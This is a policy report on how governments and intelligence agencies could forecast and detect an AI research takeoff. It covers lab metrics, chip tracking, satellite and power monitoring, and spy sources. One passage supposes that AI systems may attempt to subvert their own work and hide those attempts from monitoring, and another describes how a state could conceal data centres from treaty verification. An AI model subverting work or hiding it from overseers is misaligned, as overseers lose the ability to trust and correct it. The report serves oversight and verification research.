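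METR got its data by invitation, and Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. No Chinese developer has offered a foreign group anything comparable. A forecaster in Washington who wants to predict when a Chinese takeoff will begin therefore has to start from American data and guess how far China lags behind. An agency with a source inside the rival's project would have evidence other forecasters lack, so its forecast would be valuable even if its analysts were no better at forecasting than anyone else.

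### What a track record can show

Governments would need far too long to learn which forecasters to trust by scoring their predictions of the onset itself. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeoff a 3% chance every month and another gives it 6%. If a year passes without one, the first forecaster's estimates gave that outcome a 69% probability (0.97^12) and the second's gave it 48% (0.94^12). The ratio is only about 1.5, so someone who had thought the two equally credible should now give a 59% probability to the first being right.

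Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about eight quiet years. A takeoff would not settle the matter either, because if one began in the thirteenth month, the whole record would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only about 1.4. Yet over a year the two forecasts give very different chances of a takeoff, 31% and 52%.

This limits what forecasting tournaments and prediction markets can offer. Both identify good forecasters by their results on many questions that resolve one after another, but the onset of a takeoff is a single question that may resolve only once. The organisers would also need a definition precise enough to pay out on, and researchers have not agreed on one. In a market, traders who correctly bet on a takeoff would collect their winnings during it, when the money might be of little use to them. Because they have so little reason to trade, a price of 6 cents instead of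 3 might reflect fees and the cost of tying up money more than anyone's knowledge.

Tournament organizers could learn more, and sooner, by asking about the steps that lead up to a takeoff. Kokotajlo had put the probability of an acceleration like the one seen in 2026 at about 4%. Another forecaster who had put it at 20% would have gained a factor of five over him from that one result, more than the first forecaster above could gain from four years without a takeoff.

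Well-informed people underestimated how much AI would speed up progress in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. METR's later best guess was a speedup of about two times, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. The forecasters erred in the same direction, as one would expect of people who shared the same public data. An agency might raise its estimates somewhat to compensate, but one surprise is weak evidence of a lasting bias, and in December 2025 the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast dates later because progress seemed slow.

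### Using AI to forecast

Intelligence agencies also want AI systems to do some of the forecasting. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) examined the idea in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, written for the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed three years of research, looked at commercial tools and interviewed officials and specialists in both countries. They concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints.

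They identify two main obstacles to forecasting geopolitical crises. Such crises are rare and inconsistently recorded, so a model has little to learn from. Crises also depend on individuals, whose decisions may be impulsive and are hard to predict even with good secret intelligence.

The apparent successes fit this account. The US military used a system called Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, where there were many earlier attacks to learn from. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but one correct prediction doesn't show how many false alarms the method would raise.

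The study dates from April 2025, and AI systems have improved so much since then that its conclusion about coups and invasions may no longer hold, as the study itself anticipated. The shortage of past cases is a harder problem for takeoffs, because there have been none for even a better model to learn from. A stronger AI system might still make a good forecast by reasoning from theory and current evidence, as a human expert would. But nobody could check its accuracy on earlier takeoffs, and it would have the same public data as everyone else.

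Balakrishnan and colleagues see more promise in two narrower uses: tracking risk indicators across more data than people can read, and setting out possible outcomes immediately after a shock. Both would suit an agency watching for a takeoff. An AI system could check a rival's job advertisements, research papers and software releases every day and flag changes, so analysts would notice public clues sooner.

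### When to expect a rising hazard

A constant hazard rate means that a takeoff that hasn't started yet is equally likely to start in any given month. If the median wait is two years, it will still be two years after a year without a takeoff. This suits events that happen without any build-up, but a takeoff requires AI systems that can do most research work, and AI systems are improving. The hazard rate should rise as they gain the abilities they still lack.

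Short-range forecasts depend heavily on how the hazard rises over time. Suppose the median is still two years, but the hazard starts at zero and climbs in a straight line. The chance of a takeoff in the first three months is 1.1%, compared with 8.3% for a constant hazard. After a year without a takeoff, the chance for the next three months is 9.3%, and after two years it is 17%. Two forecasters with the same median can therefore differ about eightfold on the coming quarter, and readers won't see that disagreement if only the median is published.

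Time alone does not justify a higher monthly estimate. If a forecaster is unsure how hard the remaining problems are, a quiet year is weak evidence that they are harder than expected. A forecaster who considers monthly hazards of 3% and 6% equally likely starts with an average of 4.5% and should lower it to 4.2% after a year without a takeoff. Raising the estimate requires evidence that a known obstacle is shrinking or that the feedback loop is getting stronger.

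METR's report on Anthropic found that AI's contribution to the acceleration had grown over time, and it found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident about the lack of a bottleneck, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The evidence is good enough to reject a constant hazard for Anthropic, but not to estimate how steeply the hazard is rising.

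Over a few weeks, the risk of a takeoff probably rises in jumps rather than smoothly. A research programme's abilities jump when it finishes a new model, so much of the risk falls in the weeks after each one. Suppose an agency learned that a rival would complete a model in six weeks, and judged that the model had a 20% chance of being able to take over the research. The risk would be low for six weeks and then very high for a short time, and no public trend would show this. Anthropic completed its three unreleased models within about four months, so a 90-day window may include two or three completions. A short-range forecaster would benefit most from knowing the rival's training schedule and the early test results for the model being trained.

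## Signs inside a laboratory that self-improvement is speeding up

A foreign agency would know less about a laboratory than an observer with full access to its records, so it could detect self-improvement speeding up only if that observer could. Two reports from early 2026 propose what to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 metrics. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lists indicators from a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

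Some of these metrics measure what AI systems can do, and others record what a company does with them. Test results should change first, because an AI system has to be able to do a task before anyone gives it that task. Company records show how the company actually uses AI, but most of them lag behind changes in that use.

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic is the closest any independent group has come to full access. According to thezvi, the data included internal benchmark scores, training efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and about 15 staff interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

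### The share of research done by AI

The simplest metric is the share of code that AI systems write, which a company can calculate from its own repositories at any time. It rises early because coding was the first large part of AI research to be automated. At Anthropic, AI systems were writing more than 80% of approved code by May 2026, so the share has little room left to rise and is no longer much use as a warning.

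The amount of code a laboratory produces is also a poor sign of whether self-improvement is speeding up. In a July staff note, METR (2026) discussed possible explanations for an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. AI systems may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. They may also speed people up more than 20-fold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before and that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Some researchers may produce more code because they enjoy working this way.

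Anthropic's other published measure, the share of research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision, had reached 26% by August. It leaves out work that a person guides closely, so it rises later than the code share and is a better indicator of how close a takeoff is. However, two companies could easily differ on what counts as a unit of work and how much supervision is "high-level".

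In METR's forecasting model, a share of 26% would make research 1.35 times as fast, and a share of 80% would make it five times as fast. METR's best guess for Anthropic was about twice as fast. Neither share fits the model well, because AI systems also do work that nobody would have assigned to a person and help with work that people still lead.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures agents' running time instead. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the ratio was below one. This ratio measures effort, so an agent that spends the night on a useless approach raises it as much as one that spends the night finding a better algorithm.

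OpenAI also had an AI system classify whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The intervention rate may be a better warning sign than running time, because it would have to fall a long way before AI systems could run research alone, and the fall could begin months before that point.

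Staff surveys are quick and easy to run but unreliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not translate directly into gains for the whole company. In a broader survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported working a median of three times as fast, but said their work was only 1.4 to two times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier research showing that people overestimate these gains, gave the lowest answers of any group.

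A controlled trial would avoid this problem by assigning some tasks to people working without AI. But METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers in its trial were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI helps most, and that bias gets worse as AI improves.

Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how fast the laboratory as a whole is progressing, because research also needs compute. METR guessed in a July note that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around five, or around eight using the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic's estimate was about 40, ten times the fourfold gain its staff had reported. If the 12-fold gain from October were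 real, progress would have more than doubled by the first three estimates but fallen well short of doubling by Anthropic's.

### The pace of algorithmic progress

A takeoff is an acceleration in results, so the most direct metric is how much less compute a laboratory needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If half the compute is enough, efficiency has doubled. A laboratory cannot raise this figure by producing pointless code or running idle agents. But measuring it may require training extra models, which takes time and compute.

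Measured algorithmic progress can also speed up merely because a company is training bigger models, since some improvements increase efficiency more at larger scale. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute.

METR based its 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Infobae also reports METR's doubts about the index. It covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI systems improve fastest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually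 slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

The estimated size of an acceleration also depends on its assumed start date, which partly explains why Anthropic saw a new trend in August and Epoch AI did not. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's estimates from April, when it announced Mythos Preview. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. If it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28-fold. The second estimate covers only about two months, so a single strong model dominates it. Analysts can't distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration until more models arrive.

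Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, when the best score from any company began rising about 90% faster, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the index's growth rate long before AI systems do much of the research. "No speedup" in 2026 also meant only that progress was no faster than this already fast pace.

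Unlike outsiders, METR could include Anthropic's unreleased models in its analysis. The results from those models support Anthropic's interpretation of its own progress, but they provide little evidence about other companies, so Epoch AI may still have been right about the industry as a whole.

Even insiders would notice a speed-up late, because the scores are noisy. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so the ends of the interval are on average 3.4 points from the score. If progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, scores would rise by about 1.1 extra points a month, and the extra progress would take three months to exceed the typical uncertainty in one model's score. In the central case of the growth model, the pace goes from doubled to tenfold in 7.6 months, so the delay would take up about 40% of that time. A laboratory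 that had finished several models could shorten the delay by testing them all.

### Where the compute goes

A laboratory could label every computing job as training, experiments, internal use of AI or serving customers. A shift from serving customers to internal use would suggest that AI systems were taking on more of the research. Companies reserve hardware for large training runs months in advance, so some shifts might be visible in planning documents before they happen. Compute's share of total research spending is a cruder measure. It should rise as AI systems replace staff, but it also rises when chips get more expensive or training runs get bigger.

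Such spending can grow large. According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI inference a day in mid-August at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively.

Compute can also shift for reasons unrelated to automation. On August 7, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the decline. Someone tracking only the most advanced model would have reported a sharp slowdown even though total activity had barely changed.

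### Human decisions and unreleased models

The earliest sign that a laboratory is deliberately handing its research over to AI systems might be a change in their permissions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that each company list what its AI systems may do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. A laboratory would have to loosen these rules, or stop enforcing them, before AI systems could run its research. The written rules could mislead if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them, so the researchers also propose surveying staff about AI's role each time the company makes a major decision.

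By this standard, OpenAI was not close to a handover in August. Very little of its agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Any employee could see smaller changes. Researchers were posting fewer requests in a main technical support channel, and one team had stopped holding office hours because so few people came.

Software could track how researchers divide their day between their own experiments and directing or reviewing AI systems. This would show automation as it happened, but would miss the thinking people do away from a screen. Headcount would change much later, and might rise rather than fall. Researchers' work becomes more valuable while people remain the last bottleneck, so a laboratory might keep hiring until shortly before it no longer needed them.

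Companies can also count errors in AI-generated work and attempts by AI systems to subvert that work. A rising error rate under the same level of review would show that AI systems needed more supervision than they were getting. A low count of subversion attempts offers limited reassurance, because AI systems could be hiding others.

The gap between internal and public models is easy to measure in months or benchmark points. Toner and colleagues expect it to widen if a company values its best model more as a researcher than as a product. But safety testing or a shortage of chips to serve customers can also widen it. At Anthropic, the gap affected the measured speedup, which was 1.7-fold in the public documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.9-fold once METR included the newer unreleased models.

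### Why better data may not settle the argument

Participants with strong views at the CSET workshop fell into two camps. One expected AI to rapidly become far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other.

Earlier AI systems were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics saw this as a basic limit on the systems' intelligence, while others blamed poor software tools and expected performance to catch up once the tools improved. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous. It may mean that few tasks remain, or that AI systems are taking over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and progress will soon stall. People may also keep discovering new work that only they can do, in which case research could speed up a great deal without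 ever being fully automated.

These possibilities all begin with AI systems doing a growing share of the research, which is what the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show. They diverge only once that share is already high. In METR's model, raising the AI share from zero to 50% doubles the speed of research, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. An observer would easily notice the first change but might dismiss the second as noise.

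Tests of the hardest tasks would be more informative. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and generating ideas, to setting strategy, and they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. The available evidence suggests that AI systems still fall short there. In the "shadow evaluations" of 2026, researchers read AI-written papers on their own research questions and rejected them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November the organization tried six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, though these take people hours or days.

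These results are good evidence that AI systems could not yet replace researchers, but weaker evidence about what they could do a year later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results where success rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation 15 months later. If AI systems improve as quickly at generating ideas, the failures of 2026 would mean a delay of about a year. Toner and colleagues suggest timing how long AI systems take to climb each rung, which could give some warning before they reach the top.

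### Whether insiders would recognise the onset

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was speeding up its progress rose during 2026. In the spring, it described the overall effect as "well short of" a doubling. By autumn it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold and then 1.7-fold, and in November METR put the speedup at about twofold. METR (2026) had concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its judgment about automated research. According to the full review, that judgment relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The report also neglected the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially before automating all of it.

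Some of that increase was real, because the models were improving. But insiders may also have been late to recognise AI's contribution. By April, Anthropic's own trendline showed growth at nearly twice the earlier rate or more, but the company did not yet think AI was having that large an effect. Other causes probably contributed a lot in the first months, making AI's contribution harder to see. Even with the November report available, co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, ETV Bharat reports.

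Anthropic had agreed on a threshold in advance, which might have helped. An early 2026 version of its scaling policy calls for stronger safeguards if two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happen in one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had probably crossed that threshold already, but Anthropic, which had the best data, was still working out whether it had and said it would publish its analysis in the coming weeks.

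If a takeoff lasted a year or more, insiders would probably recognise it within a few months of its onset, in time for a government to act. In the growth model's central case, a three-month delay would leave a little over four months before the tenfold pace was reached. In the fastest cases, insiders might still be disagreeing about benchmarks when the time for useful action ran out. They would be better at anticipating a particular danger than at recognising the onset, because they know when the next model will be finished and what it will be allowed to do.

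Existing laws do little to get this information to governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but the description need not include any of the figures above. The European Union requires some disclosure of training compute, but Toner and colleagues note that its AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. Chan and colleagues, who also considered New York's law, found in September 2026 that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research use or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

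California's law protects whistleblowers at AI companies. This matters because most older protections cover only illegal conduct, and speeding up research is legal. Apart from whistleblowers, governments depend largely on what companies volunteer. A company that found its research running three times as fast as before could keep that figure secret, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that a company that feared government intervention might understate the increase.

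## What chips, data centres and power use reveal from outside

The best measures of self-improvement are in company records that a foreign agency would have to steal. Hardware is harder to hide. From a distance, an agency can estimate how many chips a rival has, find many of the buildings that hold them and calculate how much electricity they need.

### Counting chips

Analysts usually start with production, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, and three companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data. Analysts then estimate each chip designer's sales and work out who bought the chips. Epoch AI does this with financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

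Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is a high limit, since 100,000 chips are enough for a large AI data centre.

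Production totals include smuggled chips, because they start out as ordinary sales, but ownership records may list the wrong buyer. To estimate smuggling, an agency could follow payments and look for intermediaries that import more chips than their data centres could power. Even a poor estimate may be good enough to compare countries. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei, a leading Chinese chipmaker, smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as its entire domestic supply, its chip output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling matters much more when assessing a single project, because 100,000 extra chips could greatly increase its computing power while making up only 0.5% of the world's stock.

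Legal exports could change the totals faster. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The US government would at least know about those chips, since it controls their export.

### Finding and measuring the buildings

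Chip counts don't show where the chips are, which a government would need to know to watch a project or threaten to sabotage it. The best public effort to locate them is Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres, which covers 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. On December 3, 2026, these sites held an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

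Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts estimate a data centre's power use and number of chips from outside. They usually learn of a site from news, company announcements or social media, then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and fans and estimate how much heat these can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so they can estimate the computing equipment's power needs from the cooling capacity. Multiplying this figure by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, gives the peak power of the whole site. To estimate the number of chips, the analysts divide the computing equipment's power by the power per chip, assuming the site uses whatever type of chip its owner was buying one quarter earlier.

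At Google's data centre in Omaha, seven cooling towers on one building implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. Estimates are rarely this accurate. In theory, the true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate, but Epoch AI thinks that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Its estimates for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

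The largest errors come from misidentified equipment. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and calculated a power figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious external fans.

Power is also an imperfect guide to compute. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts Google's Omaha site at 199,000 H100-equivalents, using 237 MW of electricity for computing. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 on 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Google's site therefore gets almost 1.8 times as much compute from each megawatt, and an analyst who assumed that Huawei's chips were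 equally efficient would greatly overestimate the Horinger site's compute.

Public coverage of China is thin. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, counted three Chinese sites among 86 and attributed the low number to the limits of what open sources can verify. Local permits, which often give exact figures in the United States, are harder to find in many other countries. An intelligence agency has its own satellites and informants and should do better, though outsiders can't tell how much better.

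Infrared sensors can help show whether a finished data centre is running. Constant computing and cooling may keep it within a narrow temperature range day and night, as Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this purpose, but a rival state can close its airspace to drones.

Electricity records would show a data centre's large load, which hardly varies between day and night. Some other businesses have the same pattern, including cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 of these mines, some as large as 500 MW. The method also relies on the power company to share its records, so a foreign agency would probably have to steal them.

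### A cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose a rival installs 100,000 of the chips used in Nvidia's GB200 servers. Each chip uses up to 1.2 kilowatts. The table shows their total power use in megawatts, including overheads based on Epoch AI's figures.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.2 kilowatts each | 120 MW |
| All computing equipment | 1.74 times the chips | 209 MW |
| Whole site at its peak | 1.2 to 1.4 times the computing equipment | 251–292 MW |
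| Whole site on average | 60% to 80% of the peak | 150–234 MW |

Estimates for 100,000 of the older H100 chips are lower, because each uses 0.7 kilowatts. Scher and Thiergart estimate about 130 MW, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 150 MW.

A separate site of this size would be conspicuous. It would need at least as much cooling as the seven towers in Omaha provide. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW if nobody is hiding them, and this one would be at least 25 times that size. Their threshold comes from a single image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. But recognising a data centre in an image is easier than searching a country for one, and the Federation of American Scientists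 considers satellite images poorly suited to finding sites from scratch. An agency would do best to look for construction work or start from a tip.

Inside a larger commercial campus, the cluster would be visible but hard to single out. The largest campuses exceed 1,000 MW. If a campus's computing equipment uses 1,000 MW, an estimate within a factor of 1.4 could be anything from 714 to 1,400 MW, so the error could be larger than the cluster's entire 209 MW. Analysts can sometimes distinguish the parts of a campus. At Horinger, for example, two of the three zones have enough cooling for AI and the third does not. But analysts often can't tell who uses a building. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site, for example, but marks this as speculative.

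A cluster is hardest to find when it is split across many sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide groups of 5,000 chips and link 20 such groups for one large training run. They suggest that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford a 30% increase in cost. In their example, each group of H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. With newer chips, each group would need 12.5 to 15 MW, so a rival that wanted to keep every site below 10 MW would need 25 to 30 sites. In China, these sites would be hidden among many others. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, reports that the country had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023.

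Automated research may be even easier to split than a training run, because thousands of AI agents working on separate experiments don't need the constant fast connections that the chips in one training run do. Many experiments are also small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Nobody could find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale, so a project at the frontier would still need some big clusters for testing.

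### Looking for undeclared sites

Most research on hidden data centres concerns treaties, under which a state might declare some of its compute and conceal the rest. Scher and Thiergart rate it highly feasible for governments to start using visual and infrared satellite surveillance within a year, but they do not expect it to find everything. AI data centres may be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, or even from other industrial buildings, in satellite images. A state could also power a hidden site with its own generators, since a large naval reactor can produce more than 100 MW. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for buildings.

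Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more sceptical of satellite images and inspections, which they class as supplementary, partly because a determined state could get around them. Well-hidden sites and AI development spread across many small clusters would be hard to find with either method. They put more weight on security features in the chips, sensors attached to the chips, and information from people. They think hiding a data centre would usually involve more people who might talk.

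Smaller sites are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that at 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, a data centre has cooling equipment that looks oddly large for the building. At 1,000, it can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and at 100 it fits in a 12-metre container. They can't rule out even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected if its owner is actively hiding it, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

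Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but maintenance would be a severe problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on about 16,000 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Engineers can't easily replace a cable inside a sealed capsule. Satellites would probably not detect the heat in most waters, but they could see the capsules under construction, and the few ships able to lay the power cables could be tracked by other means. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely hiding places.

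IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without a rival's cooperation. Better methods would help most against a rival that hides its chips, but without a treaty, a rival has much less reason to hide them. It can build a large commercial data centre openly, earn money from customers and use the same chips for automated research whenever it chooses.

### Who is using the chips

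Compute shows a rival's capacity but not how the rival is using it. The chips that serve customers can also train models or run AI systems that do research, so a company could start a software takeoff without adding a building. New construction is weak evidence that a takeoff is coming, because the industry is already growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

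Changes in power use reveal more about what the chips are doing. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), large training runs keep thousands of chips near full power for days or months, whereas the power used to run finished models, called inference, varies with users' requests. Training also repeats the same sequence of calculations, which gives its power use a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method for finding that rhythm in a whole site's electricity use, even if the rhythm drifts. The method needs a power meter, and it was tested on simulated data because real measurements were not available.

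In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples of its power use while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A hardened version of the classifier caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases, even though it had not trained on the disguise being tested.

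That is strong evidence that chips leave a recognisable trace, but that isn't enough to detect a takeoff. Putting a probe on a chip requires access to the server, and the signals from thousands of chips are hard to separate in a site's total power use. More importantly, the classifier has no category for automated research. AI agents that write code for the company's researchers run inference, as do agents that write code for customers, and both may use power in the same way. Baker and colleagues call power-based classification too coarse to verify rules about particular kinds of AI development.

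A switch from customers to internal research might still change a site's daily pattern of power use. Suppose a site's customers need 400 MW during the day and 200 MW at night, while its other work uses a steady 600 MW. If the company gave half of the customers' chips to research agents that ran around the clock, the nightly drop would shrink from 200 to 100 MW and the daytime peak would stay about the same. The change would be clear in an hourly electricity record. But the drop could also shrink because the company had moved some customers to another site, gained users in other time zones or started selling agents that work overnight. The company could also hide the switch by slowing its research agents at night, though they would then get less work done.

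A switch from one kind of internal work to another would be even harder to detect. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model, other work soon took up most of the freed chips, so an outsider measuring power use might not have noticed the change.

An agency could instead estimate a rival's internal compute use by subtracting customer use from total compute. It could judge customer use from revenue, prices, usage limits and how quickly the public models respond. But errors in the estimates make this method unreliable. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and customers use 50. If the agency's estimate of the total is within a factor of 1.4, it could be anywhere from 71 to 140, which leaves 21 to 90 units for internal use even if the customer figure is perfect. A real rise in internal use from 50 units to 70 would be too small to detect. Tracking changes at the same sites with the same method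 would cancel some of the error, but only if the agency could also measure customer use frequently.

The developer has the best data on how its chips are used. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many each developer uses, though perhaps not for what, and a power company knows only a data centre's total power use. A government could demand these records at home, but abroad it would have to steal them or negotiate for meters inside the data centres.

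### How far physical evidence can date a takeoff

Physical evidence can rule out many projects as candidates for a takeoff, at least for a time. Horinger has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If American analysts decided that a takeoff needed more compute than any single Chinese project had, they could watch the few developers closest to that level. But nobody knows how much compute a takeoff needs, and the amount falls as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, work that required 10,000 chips would need about 1,100 two years later. DeepSeek's progress with modest compute is another reason to watch smaller developers too.

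If a project still lacks the compute it needs, outsiders can see its data centres being built long before they open. At Horinger, earlier buildings took about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to full operation. Epoch AI expects Building 6, which was under construction in August 2026, to open in February 2028. It based that date on the average of the two-year figure and its 550-day estimate for a similar building elsewhere. The two figures differ by about six months, so the forecast is precise enough for a yearly assessment but not for a 90-day warning.

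Satellite images can date the opening more closely after it happens. Epoch AI judges that a building is running when colours blur over its cooling fans, which indicates that the fans are moving, and sometimes when water vapour is visible. One Horinger building was not fully operational on March 5, 2026 but was by May 12. Another was unfinished on May 12 and running by August 18. These intervals of about ten and 14 weeks would use up most or all of a 90-day warning period. A government that took images every few days could shorten them, but it would only learn more precisely when the capacity arrived.

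Intelligence agencies can't use new buildings to date a takeoff at a developer that already has enough compute. Beijing would have this problem with the leading American companies, which Chan and colleagues estimate already have the chips for a vast AI workforce. Physical evidence would be much more useful for dating a takeoff that depended on new chip factories.

In a software takeoff, the most useful date power data could provide is probably the end of a large training run, because much of the risk comes in the weeks after a new model is ready. If an agency had a meter at the right site and the detection method worked on real data, it might see the regular power pattern of a months-long run stop. But the run might have failed or moved elsewhere, and even a successful model might need further training before it was useful as a researcher. Power data would not show whether the model could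 take over the research, so the agency would need test results or someone who had seen them.

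## What spies, intercepts, leaks and published work reveal

Once a developer releases an AI system, analysts abroad can test it and watch for its effects on the economy. Scher and Thiergart think a secret system that only its developer uses is harder to monitor, and warn that two of its main uses, AI research and hacking, may be difficult to detect. These uses also matter most in a software takeoff. To learn about them, an agency needs an insider, access to the developer's communications or computers, or a leak.

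The table compares these sources with published papers and released models. The delays are rough.

| Source | Best evidence on | Usual delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited insiders | The decision to automate; ability | Days to months | They see only part of the project, or the rival controls them |
| Intercepts and stolen files | The decision; onset | Hours to weeks | The rival plants false material |
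| Whistleblowers and leaks | Ability; sometimes onset | Unpredictable | Exaggeration and forgery |
| Published papers | Ability | Months, if they appear at all | Developers choose what to publish |
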